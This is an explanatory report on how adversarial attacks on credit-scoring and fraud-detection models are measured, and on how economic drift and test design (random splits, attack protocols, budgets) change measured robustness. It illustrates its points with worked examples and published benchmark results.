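# Adversarial robustness of financial machine-learning models under changing economic conditions

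## Background: manipulated inputs and changing economies

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research on it concerns images, where a change too small to see can make a model mistake one object for another. Financial models face a simpler version of the problem, because some of the people who supply their inputs can profit by supplying false ones. Banks use these models to decide who gets a loan, payment firms to stop fraud, and traders to forecast prices.

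Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans with known outcomes. For each new application, the model receives a row of numbers, x (income, existing debts, loan amount and so on), and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the applicant will default. The lender declines applicants whose scores are at or above a threshold and lends to the rest. Default is the "positive" case, as disease is in a medical test, because it is what the model is meant to detect.

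### Measuring the lender's model

Suppose the lender looks back at seven loans. Three borrowers defaulted, and the model had scored them 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. The other four repaid, with scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05.

The usual measure of such a model's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, expresses it as the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Three defaulters and four repayers make twelve pairs. The defaulter at 0.70 outranks all four repayers, the one at 0.40 outranks three, and the one at 0.20 outranks two, so nine of the twelve pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

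AUROC does not depend on the threshold, although the lender's losses do. With the threshold at 0.35, the model flags the applicants at 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. It misses one of the three defaulters, so the false negative rate is 1/3. Recall is the share of defaulters that the model catches, here 2/3. Precision is the share of flagged applicants who default, also 2/3 here. As the lender lowers the threshold, recall rises and precision tends to fall. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A simple way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each defaulter. Here those precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, which gives a PR-AUC of 0.76.

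AUROC and PR-AUC diverge when positive cases are rare. Fraud made up about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority (2025) and the European Central Bank. If a model screens a million payments, 100 of them fraudulent, and catches 90 of the frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine payments (9,999), its AUROC will be high. But fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be a real fraud, so its PR-AUC will be low.

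In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a US platform that matched borrowers with investors. Their logistic regression, a standard tool of credit scoring, reached an AUROC of about 0.90. It flagged 76% of defaulters, so its false negative rate was 24%. Of the applicants it flagged, 54% defaulted.

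### What an adversarial input is

Suppose that one of the seven borrowers, the defaulter who scored 0.40, overstates her income. Her score drops to 0.25, and she gets the loan. AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.67 because eight of the 12 pairs are now in the right order, down from nine. That change looks modest, but the false negative rate rises alarmingly, from one third to two thirds.

Testers also report an attack success rate, which counts only cases that the model handled correctly before the attack. If the defaulter at 0.70 had tried the same trick and failed, the rate among defaulters would be one in two. The rate excludes the defaulter at 0.20 because the model had missed him without any attack.

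Formally, an adversarial input is x + δ, where x is the honest application and δ (delta) is a list of changes, one for each field. The attack succeeds if the score of x is at or above the threshold and the score of x + δ is below it. A test has to limit δ somehow, or every applicant could turn into a millionaire. The limit is the perturbation budget ε (epsilon), and the usual rule is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest single change in the list. Each field may therefore move by up to ε, and all of them may do so at once.

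Income and debt ratios come in different units, so testers rescale the fields first. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled every continuous field to run from 0 to 1 and set the budget for changes, ε, at 0.1, a tenth of the range. If incomes in the data ran from zero to $250,000, an applicant could add up to $25,000. Outliers can make this amount unrealistically large. The largest income in the raw Lending Club file is about $8.7 million, and a tenth of that is nearly twelve times the average income of $74,000. The researchers removed implausible values before rescaling, so the dollar amount allowed depends on the cutoff they chose.

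To find a damaging δ within the budget, testers commonly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, promoted as the strongest attack available to anyone who relies on gradients alone. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ]

- xₜ is the application after t steps, starting from the honest one.
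- y is the true outcome, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from that outcome.
- ∇ₓL is the gradient, which gives for each field how fast the loss rises as the field increases.
- sign keeps only the direction of each entry, up or down.
- α (alpha) is the size of the step.
- Π is the projection: any field that has strayed more than ε from its honest value goes back to the limit.

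PGD repeatedly nudges every field a little in the direction that makes the model more wrong, and pulls back any change that exceeds the limit. Niewzwaag and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01. Ten steps are enough to reach a limit of 0.1, and the others matter only if the gradient changes direction on the way. In a logistic regression it never does, because the score depends on a weighted sum of the fields. Consistent with this, a one-step attack that moved the full 0.1 at once lowered the logistic regression's AUROC from 0.904 to 0.862, the same drop as with PGD.

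The ε budget rule comes from image research, where it represents a change too small for anyone to notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this makes little sense for tabular data. It is unclear whether changing a payment from $200 to $201, or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, is "perceptible", and a fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector does not care whether the change was large. They would limit attackers by what each alteration costs them and let the budget grow with the possible gain. This seems a better description of attacks in finance, but both Niewzwaag and colleagues and Baviskar keep the ε rule.

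An input's fields must also be consistent with one another. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) gives the example of a loan whose total must equal the monthly payment times the number of months. An attack that changes only one of these figures produces an application that no lender would accept as valid.

### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

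PGD uses the model's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology for the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Very few loan applicants have a copy of the lender's model, so testers use white-box attacks mainly to approximate the worst case.

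A black-box attacker can still learn a good deal about a model. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes a fraudster who obtains many cards and tries payment after payment. The bank blocks some of the cards, but the fraudster learns from the pattern of refusals which payments the model accepts.

Knowing the model affects who benefits from an attack more than how much damage it does. When Niewzwaag and colleagues pushed some of the same fields to extreme values without using the gradient, AUROC fell about as far as under PGD. But the models flagged more applicants than before, whereas PGD had reduced the number. The random false values therefore worsened the lender's ranking without helping applicants who wanted a loan.

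All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a model already in use. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data on which the lender trains or retrains the model. Lunghi and colleagues think poisoning is very difficult in card fraud, because outsiders cannot normally reach the training data and even many fraudsters working together could hardly inject enough payments to matter, given how many a system handles every day. However, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, count it among the threats to financial models, including slow poisoning over successive rounds of retraining.

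### Who manipulates inputs in finance

Some borrowers give false information on mortgage applications. New Zealand Police's *FCPN Product* (2026), an overview of mortgage fraud, lists false statements about income, employment, assets, liabilities and the source of the deposit. Cotality's *Mortgage fraud risk rises due to high mortgage rates* (2026) estimates that one in 119 US mortgage applications showed signs of fraud in the second quarter of 2026. Cotality sells fraud detection, and the estimate comes from its own scoring software.

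An applicant cannot alter a date of birth or a past bankruptcy. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) calls such fields immutable, gives a customer's transaction history as an example, and requires the perturbation δ to be zero for them. Niewzwaag and colleagues let the attacker change income, debt-to-income ratio, credit card balance, the share of the card limit in use, loan purpose and postal code. The two card fields are doubtful choices because lenders normally get them from a credit bureau. An applicant would have to pay down the cards to change them, and someone who does that may really have become a safer borrower.

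In most fraudulent card payments in Europe, the fraudster issues the payment, typically with stolen card details or credentials, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). The fraudster chooses the amount, the merchant, the time and often the device, but cannot change the account's history. Fraud models rely heavily on that history, comparing each payment with features that summarize how the cardholder has used the account before. With bank transfers, fraudsters in most European countries more often manipulate the payer into sending the money than issue the payment themselves, so the device and login are the victim's own.

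Traders can place misleading orders. US law forbids spoofing, which the CFTC, the country's derivatives regulator, describes as making bids or offers with the intent to cancel them before execution. In May 2026, the CFTC settled a case against a trader who had allegedly done this about 50 times in 2019 in Treasury bond futures. According to Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged 'spoofing' in Treasury futures market* (2026), the orders gave false signals of supply or demand and drew others into trading against his real positions. A model that uses the list of open orders as input receives the same false signals. A spoofer controls the price, size and timing of his own orders, but not completed trades or other people's orders, and he risks having a fake order filled before he can cancel it.

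### How the economy changes under the model

Financial data are nonstationary, meaning that their probability distribution changes over time. A regime is a period of broadly similar conditions, such as calm or stress. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021), in *Black-box model risk in finance*, point out that there is only one historical path of data, and that a model of option prices may have been trained only on a period of low volatility. Even when the data include turbulent months, there are few of them, and training tends to favour performance in common conditions.

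The general term for such change is drift, which comes in three kinds. Here, p(x) is the mix of applications and p(y | x) is the probability of each outcome given the application.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. US mortgages went through something close to this in 2026, when loans for house purchases rose from 59% of applications in the first quarter to 72% in the second and the share for refinancing fell. Cotality regards purchase loans as more open to fraud. Its estimate of the share of applications with signs of fraud rose from one in 129 in the first quarter, as reported by HousingWire, to one in 119 in the second. The new mix could explain the entire rise if purchase applications show such signs about twice as often as refinancing applications and neither rate changed.

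Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, p(y), while the distribution of features within each outcome, p(x | y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses this definition and takes its motivation from medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. In lending, an example would be a recession that raised the default rate from 5% to 10% without changing the features of defaulters or repayers as groups. An applicant whose true risk used to be 20% would now have a risk of about 35%, but the old model would still return 0.20. AUROC would not change, since it only compares defaulters with repayers and both groups look the same as before.

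Under concept shift, the same application carries a different risk than before, even if the mix of applications is unchanged. When a central bank raises interest rates sharply, a household with a variable-rate mortgage may become much more likely to default than one with a fixed rate, even though both submit the same applications as a year earlier. Label shift also raises p(y | x) but keeps applicants in the same order of risk, whereas concept shift can reorder them and make the model's ranking less accurate even without an attacker. A downturn usually brings all three kinds of drift together.

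Researchers often use the VIX to date such periods. The exchange operator Cboe calculates this index from the prices of options on the S&P 500. Investors pay more for options when they expect large price moves, so the VIX gauges expected volatility over the next 30 days. A reading of 20 corresponds to an expected volatility of 20% a year, or about 6% over a month. The index closed above 80 in November 2008 and again in March 2020. The VIX tracks stress in the stock market, and households can come under stress at different times. US unemployment kept rising for almost a year after the index peaked in 2008.

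Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, used the VIX to separate calm from stressed periods and found that the same attack did nearly twice as much damage to a consumer credit model in stressed periods. A lender that gets a reassuring result from testing its model in a quiet year therefore needs to know whether a robustness figure measured in one period holds in another.

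## What a static robustness test measures and what it leaves out

Researchers usually measure robustness with a static test, in which they subject one model to one kind of attack on one fixed dataset. The test has five steps:

1. Pool the records, whatever their dates.
2. Split them at random into a training part and a test part. Testers often stratify the split, which means that they keep the share of defaults or frauds the same in both parts.
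3. Train the model on the training part.
4. Attack the records in the test part within a budget ε.
5. Report one number, such as AUROC under attack or the attack success rate.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar followed these steps with a small neural network that predicts credit defaults. Ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.05 lowered its AUROC from 0.735 to 0.658 and its accuracy from 81% to 74%. The size of the drop depended heavily on ε. AUROC was about 0.71 at ε = 0.01 and about 0.56, not far above chance, at ε = 0.10. Baviskar does not name the credit dataset or give its dates, so readers cannot tell whether the loans come from good years, bad years or both.

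In the same study, adversarial training raised AUROC under attack to 0.666 and AUROC without an attack to 0.743. The attack still lowered AUROC by 0.077, almost exactly as much as it had for the original model, so by this measure the training added almost no resistance.

Baviskar also calculated how the attack changed a lender's expected loss, which is the probability of default times the share of the loan lost in a default times the amount outstanding, summed over all loans. It rose by about 5%. Cheating by applicants should lower expected loss, because they want lower default-risk scores. Expected loss probably rose because PGD in this study pushes every score away from the true outcome. This makes defaulters look safe, but it also makes good borrowers look risky, and most credit data contain more good borrowers than bad ones. Few real applicants would manipulate their data to look riskier.

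### Four things that stay fixed

A static test freezes the data, the model, the budget and the attacker.

A static robustness test uses one sample of past borrowers or payments, and the tester treats a loan from 2009 and a loan from 2017 as draws from the same population. The model comes from a single training run. A lender may use a model for years and then retrain it, but the test does not measure how robustness changes over those years or after retraining.

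The budget is a single value of ε, and its meaning depends on how the tester scaled the fields. In the test by Niewzwaag and colleagues, an ε of 0.1 was a tenth of a field's whole range. Baviskar measured fields in standard deviations, so an ε of 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation, usually a much smaller change. The two AUROC losses are therefore not comparable, even though both studies used PGD to attack credit models. A model that withstands attacks at one budget can also fail at another. In *TabularBench*, a benchmark of attacks on tabular models, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested a phishing-link detector whose accuracy under attack was 92% at a budget of 0.5 and zero at a budget of 5.

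In a static robustness test, the attacker is an algorithm whose method, knowledge of the model and list of fields to change are all fixed. The test leaves out costs and profits.

A static test holds its conditions fixed so that models can be compared. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public leaderboard for image models and ran the same four attacks on more than 120 of them. On one standard set of small photographs, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

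A static robustness test measures robust accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right whatever the attacker does within a set budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a model of realistic size, so testers run attacks and count the failures they find. A weak attack can miss failures and make the model look more robust than it is, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

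### How pooling hides a bad period

Suppose that 90% of the attacked cases come from calm periods, in which 5% of attacks succeed, and 10% come from stress periods, in which 25% succeed. The pooled attack success rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%

A lender that plans for 7% of attacks to succeed will see 25% succeed during economic stress, even though neither the model nor the attacker has changed. The lender could have found the higher rate in its own test data by measuring calm and stressed periods separately.

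The pooled rate excludes cases that the model gets wrong without an attack, so it can improve when the model does badly under stress. Suppose now that 90% of all frauds occur in calm periods and 10% in stress, and that the model, without any attack, catches 80% of the frauds in calm periods but only 50% in stress. Stress cases then make up 6.5% of the cases included in the pooled rate, and the rate drops to 6.3%.

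AUROC has a different problem, because pooling creates pairs of borrowers from different periods. Suppose a model knows the unemployment rate but nothing useful about individual applicants, and gives everyone in a bad year a higher risk score than anyone in a good year. Out of 100 borrowers in each year, 10 default in the good year and 30 in the bad one. Within each year the ranking is random, so AUROC is 0.5. For all 200 borrowers together it is 0.66, because many pairs match a defaulter from the bad year with a repayer from the good year. The extra 0.16 doesn't help lenders, who never have to choose between applicants from different years. It also makes attacks look less harmful, since applicants cannot change the unemployment rate. Even if an attack gave every defaulter a lower risk score than every repayer from the same year, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.42.

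Default rates in the Lending Club data vary over time. According to *CredWise* (2026), borrowers defaulted on 19.7% of loans from 2007 to 2016, 23.1% from 2017 and 15.8% from 2018, or 20.0% overall. The 2007 to 2016 figure pools ten years that include the financial crisis.

Separating loans by year is not enough to isolate the economy's effect, because researchers normally keep only loans with a final outcome, and the recent loans that have one are those that ended early. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a default rate of 15.6% for 2013 and 23.3% for 2016 in a public loan dataset with this kind of selection. Its analysis could not establish whether the borrowers had changed or only the selection of loans.

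### How a random split lets the future into training

Suppose a dataset covers loans made from 2007 to 2018, and a random quarter of them is held out for testing. A model scoring a 2009 test loan has already trained on about three quarters of the loans made after it, which a lender in 2009 could not have had. It has also trained on loans from the financial crisis before being tested on others from the same period.

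The best-known measurement of this error comes from malware detection. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. Under ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the records at random into ten parts and uses each part once for testing, the detectors had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

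The reason is that malware comes in families of near-copies. A random split puts at least one member of almost every family in the training set, but a detector in use encounters families that appeared after it was trained. Some payment fraud probably has the same structure, since a gang that finds a working method will repeat it. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from five years. The first detector fell from 0.85 to 0.47, and a neural network that used the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

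Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for testing malware detectors fairly. Every training record must be older than every test record. Within each test period, malicious and harmless apps must come from the same dates, because otherwise a model can learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malicious apps in the test must match the share in the real world. In credit, a tester would break the second rule by combining defaults from a recession with repayments from a boom. Breaking the third can change the results substantially. One detector, trained mostly on malware, had an F1 score of 0.45 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.94 when 90% were.

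To summarize performance over time, they introduced the area under time:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σₖ [ f(xₖ₊₁) + f(xₖ) ] / 2, with k running from 1 to N − 1

- f is any performance measure, such as F1.
- N is the number of test periods after training, for example 24 months.
- f(xₖ) is the measure in period k alone.

The formula averages each period's score with the next, then averages the results, so the first and last periods count half as much as the others. A model with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive quarters has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6. A model that scores 0.6 in every quarter has the same AUT, so AUT can hide a bad period just as pooling does. It is still useful for choosing between models. Over 24 months, a neural network had an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.58 and 0.32 for the two original detectors, although cross-validation had put the network about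 level with the better of those two. A tester could also replace f with a measure of performance under attack, as rolling tests of attack success do.

In finance the error seems smaller and less regular. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared random with time-ordered testing while keeping the amount of training data equal. The random split raised AUROC by 0.013 on a public file of 284,807 card payments and by 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 of them. The payments span only two days, so a changing economy cannot explain these increases. On 92 currency pairs, a random split gave no advantage, which Roth attributes to the absence of patterns a model could exploit.

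For models that read financial news, *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) reports scores up to about 6.5 times as high with a random split as with a time-ordered one. That ratio is unstable because the time-ordered scores were close to zero (the best was 0.06 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Testers also cannot subtract a standard correction, because the size of the effect varies. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of online advertising, a random split raised AUROC by about 0.014 compared with one test day and by almost nothing compared with another.

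All of these comparisons measure performance without an attacker, so they do not show how far a random split distorts an attack success rate. Pendlebury and colleagues describe an attack as an artificial worst case of drift, and argue that researchers must remove the errors of timing and proportion before they can evaluate defences realistically.

### How the rules of the attack change the result

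Even when the data are fixed, the tester has to decide what the attacker may do. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *FraudBench* by keeping everything else the same. They used four public datasets and treated them all as static: Lending Club loans, online payments from the IEEE-CIS competition, the card payments that Roth also appears to have used, and simulated card payments called Sparkov. They drew a tenth of the records from each dataset and split them at random, stratified by outcome, into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

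They tested three kinds of model. One was a neural network with two hidden layers, and another was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees and is a common choice for fraud detection in practice. The last was an ensemble that averages the outputs of a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. The main attack was a version of PGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.1 standard deviations, which they ran under four protocols:

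- In protocol A, the attacker may change any field in any way within the budget.
- In protocol B, the tester runs the same attack and afterwards discards altered records that break the rules of the data.
- In protocol C1, the attack repairs the record after each step so that it obeys certain rules again.
- In protocol C2, the attack also leaves alone all fields that a real attacker could not change.

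The Lending Club data show what a repair involves. The monthly instalment follows from the loan amount P, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = P · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If the attack lowers the amount to $9,500 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the record becomes inconsistent. Protocol C1 changes the instalment to $315.54 and continues the attack from the corrected record.

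The table gives the results for the neural network without any defence. A valid success is an altered record that obeys all the rules and changes the model's decision. The counts are averages over the three seeds.

| Dataset | PR-AUC, no attack | PR-AUC, A | PR-AUC, C1 | PR-AUC, C2 | Valid successes, B | Valid successes, C1 | Valid successes, C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
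| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.412 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.501 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | – | – | 0 | – | – |

On the Lending Club loans, filtering out invalid records after the attack leaves 3.7 successes among roughly 27,000 test loans. An attack constrained to produce valid records from the start finds 2,832.3, more than a tenth of the test loans. A tester could mistake the first count for evidence that the model is safe, but it is low because the original attack was bad at producing valid applications. Under attack, the model's PR-AUC is 0.105, compared with about 0.20 for a random ranking, since a fifth of these borrowers defaulted. The attacked model therefore ranks defaulters as safer than repayers.

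The attacker succeeded more often in C2 than in C1, even though it could change fewer fields. The attack changed the decision on about 2,830 records under each protocol, but in C1 roughly a quarter of those records still broke some rule that the repair did not cover, and in C2 none did. The attack in C1 had most likely broken those rules by altering fields that it did not need.

On IEEE-CIS the error is in the opposite direction. The unconstrained attack cut PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.075, which suggests a useless detector. Under C2, PR-AUC was 0.412 and only 4.3 attacks succeeded. Repairing the records as in C1 raised PR-AUC only to 0.079, so the detector's apparent security comes mainly from the list of fields that the attacker may not change. The comparison is imperfect because fewer than half of the altered records in C1 obeyed all the rules, while all of those in C2 did. Zeng, Bi and colleagues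 call their list conservative, but a fraudster who could influence a few more of the fields might do far more damage.

A static test can therefore overstate or understate a model's security even before any drift occurs. Filtering made the Lending Club model look safe when it was not. The IEEE-CIS model looked defenceless because the test assumed an attacker with powers that no real attacker could have.

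C2 also has gaps, and the budget causes one of them. The researchers represent a category such as merchant type by a row of columns, with a 1 for the actual type and a 0 for each of the others. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can turn the 1 into 0.9 and a 0 into 0.1, which describes a payment that goes mostly to a grocer and slightly to a petrol station. The repair sets the largest entry back to 1 and the rest to 0, which always restores the original type. No attacker in C1 or C2 can therefore switch to another merchant type, although someone with a stolen card can do so easily. On Sparkov, the repair raised PR-AUC under attack from 0.005 to 0.440, but some of that gain may not reflect robustness against real attackers.

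The card-payment data provide little evidence either way. Their fields are anonymous, so the researchers had no rules to enforce, and a tenth of the file contains only about 50 frauds, about ten of them in the test set. With so few test frauds, PR-AUC under attack had a standard deviation of 0.26 across seeds.

The choice of protocol can also change which model a bank would pick. XGBoost has no gradient for PGD to follow, so Zeng, Bi and colleagues compared the three kinds of model with a black-box attack. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network did best under protocol A (PR-AUC 0.109) and XGBoost did worst (0.037). Under protocol B, XGBoost came first and the neural network last. But filtering removes most of the attack under B and leaves scores close to those without any attack, so that ranking mainly reflects ordinary performance. The researchers did not run the black-box attack under C1 or C2,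 so their results don't show how well XGBoost alone resists an attacker who submits only valid records.

Simonetto and colleagues had already found that ordinary performance is a poor predictor of robustness. They trained five kinds of neural network on Lending Club loans, again with a random stratified split, and attacked only loans that the models had correctly classified as bad. Their attack searches for records that obey the rules of the data, and an invalid record counts as a failed attack. The networks' accuracies were between 66% and 70% before the attack and between 0% and 54% under it. Among networks without adversarial training, resistance to an unconstrained attack did not predict resistance to one that obeyed the rules. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, sees a similar pattern in network intrusion detection, where careful studies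 reach different conclusions about which algorithm is best and differences in test design are the simplest explanation.

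## How a shift in the data changes the success of an attack

Attacks on a lender's model can succeed more often in one year than in another, even if the model stays the same and applicants cheat in the same way and by the same amount. This can happen because the applicants' true data differ between the two years. A few lines of algebra show why for a linear model.

### How far an attack can move a score

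A linear model scores an application x with d fields as

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Logistic regression uses them to compute the sum s, then converts s into a probability between 0 and 1. The conversion keeps applicants in the same order, so a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on s. For instance, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to s = 0.

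If an applicant changes the fields by δ, the score changes by

s(x + δ) − s(x) = w₁δ₁ + … + w_d·δ_d

Under a budget of ε, field i contributes at most ε|wᵢ|, so the whole score can move by at most

m = ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

An applicant gets the full reduction by lowering every field with a positive weight by ε and raising every field with a negative weight by ε. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and an ε of 0.1, m is 0.35. The sum excludes fields that the applicant cannot change.

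The limit m is the same for every applicant in every year. An attack can turn a refusal into a loan only if the honest score is at or above the threshold and less than m above it. The model and the budget fix the width of this band, and the data determine how many people are in it.

### The same attack in calm and stress

Suppose that defaulters' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that the threshold is 0, and that every defaulter uses an attack that lowers the score by 0.5. In a calm period, their mean score before the attack is 2. The model would miss the 2.3% of defaulters who score below 0 without the attack, and the attack raises that share to 6.7% by also pushing those who would have scored between 0 and 0.5 below the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for lower means.

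| Mean score of defaulters | Missed, no attack | Missed under attack | Added by the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (calm) | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 4.5% |
| 1.2 (stress) | 11.5% | 24.2% | 12.7 points | 14.3% |
| 0.25 | 40.1% | 59.9% | 19.7 points | 33.0% |
| −1.5 | 93.3% | 97.7% | 4.4 points | 65.9% |

The attack's damage roughly triples from the calm period to the stress period on both measures. In the last row, the attack adds 4.4 points, the same as in the calm period, because the model barely works and catches few defaulters even without the attack. But about two in three of those few escape by cheating.

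Drift can therefore raise or lower the measured damage, and the direction can depend on the metric. The added misses peak when the mean is in the middle of the band, at 0.25, and then decline, while the success rate keeps rising. A tester comparing the second row with the fourth could correctly report that the attack had become much less harmful, using added misses, or much more harmful, using the success rate. Publishing the false negative rate with and without the attack is safest, because the other two measures can be calculated from those rates.

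A shift that makes an attack cause more missed defaults may not increase its effect on AUROC. Suppose that repayers are honest and that their scores are also normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. In the calm period, the attack lowers AUROC from 0.983 to 0.961. If stress lowers only the defaulters' scores, the attack lowers AUROC from 0.940 to 0.885, a drop of 0.055 instead of 0.022. If stress instead lowers everyone's score by 0.8, as could happen when inflation raises nominal incomes, the attack still lowers AUROC by 0.022, because AUROC here depends only on the gap between the two groups' mean scores. Yet the attack adds nearly three times as many missed defaults as it did in the calm period.

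### What each kind of drift does

Covariate shift changes the mix of applications and so the number of people in the band, which can make attacks succeed more or less often. If a competitor stops serving borderline applicants and they come to this lender, more defaulters will be close enough to the threshold to cheat their way past it. If the newcomers are people with very heavy debts, defaulters' scores will move up and away from the threshold, and fewer attacks will succeed.

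Label shift leaves the distribution of scores unchanged among defaulters and among non-defaulters, so it doesn't change the attack's success rate among defaulters or the false negative rate, whether measured with or without the attack. But the number of bad loans changes with the default rate. Using the calm-period figures above, the attack adds 22 missed defaults per 10,000 applications when the default rate is 5% and 44 when it is 10%.

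Concept shift does not move applicants' scores, so the attack can overturn exactly as many refusals as before. But if people whom the model scored as fairly safe begin to default, the mean score of defaulters falls, as it did from 2 to 1.2 in the example. Concept shift is the hardest of the three to notice. A lender can detect a change in the mix of applications by counting the applicants in the band on the day they apply, but concept shift does not change that count, so the lender discovers it only when loans go bad.

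The spread of the scores matters as well as their mean. Baviskar attributes his result for consumer loans to a narrower spread of scores under stress.

A neural network's score is more sensitive to changes in the inputs in some regions of the data than in others, so a shift can also move applicants to a region where the same attack budget changes the score more. The applicants' distance to the threshold then explains only part of the change in the attack's success.

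*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how much the shape of the data can matter. In it, 100 fields are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attacker can change each field by up to 0.1. If the outcome depends only on whether the first field exceeds 0.5, an attack can fool a perfectly accurate model in 20% of cases. If it depends on whether the sum of all the fields exceeds 50, an attack can fool an equally accurate model in at least 75% of cases. This is because changing every field by 0.1 can move the sum by 10, while for independent fields most unaltered sums lie within about 3 of the threshold.

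They also altered a standard set of small photographs by pushing the colour values towards their extremes, and trained a new model adversarially on each version. Robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Because they retrained the model each time, the experiment shows how much robustness a dataset allows, and a lender's fixed model could react differently. They suspected that greater distances between the classes explained the gain, but when they built three sets of handwritten digits with the same average distance between classes, robustness still ranged from 91.3% to 98.6%.

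### Evidence from image models

The largest experiment that changes only the data also uses images. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected or trained 706 models designed to resist attacks. They attacked each model on ordinary test pictures and then, with the same method and budget, on pictures from 23 data shifts. Fifteen shifts were corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity, and the other eight were separate collections of pictures showing the same kinds of object.

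When the pictures shifted, average robust accuracy fell by 18 and 20 percentage points on small photographs, under two measures of the attack budget, and by 27 points on larger ones. Part of this fall occurs because the models also recognise fewer of the shifted pictures when nobody attacks them. The published scores of two models, ranked first and 111th on the ordinary pictures, make it possible to separate this effect from that of the attack.

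| Model and pictures | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy | Lost to the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, ordinary | 93.2% | 70.7% | 22.5 points | 24% |
| 1st, shifted | 76.0% | 44.4% | 31.6 points | 42% |
| 111th, ordinary | 83.3% | 43.3% | 40.0 points | 48% |
| 111th, shifted | 64.9% | 25.3% | 39.6 points | 61% |

The attack reduced the weaker model's performance by almost exactly as many points after the shift as before, but the attack's success rate rose from 48% to 61%. The two metrics disagree in real models, as they did in the worked example.

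The fall in robust accuracy was fairly predictable. When Li, Wang and colleagues plotted each model's robust accuracy after a shift against its robust accuracy before it, the points lay close to a straight line, which for most shifts accounted for more than 90% of the variation between models. Researchers already knew of such a pattern for ordinary accuracy, but according to the FAQ on the OODRobustBench website, that did not imply the same pattern for robust accuracy, because models that gain accuracy often lose robustness.

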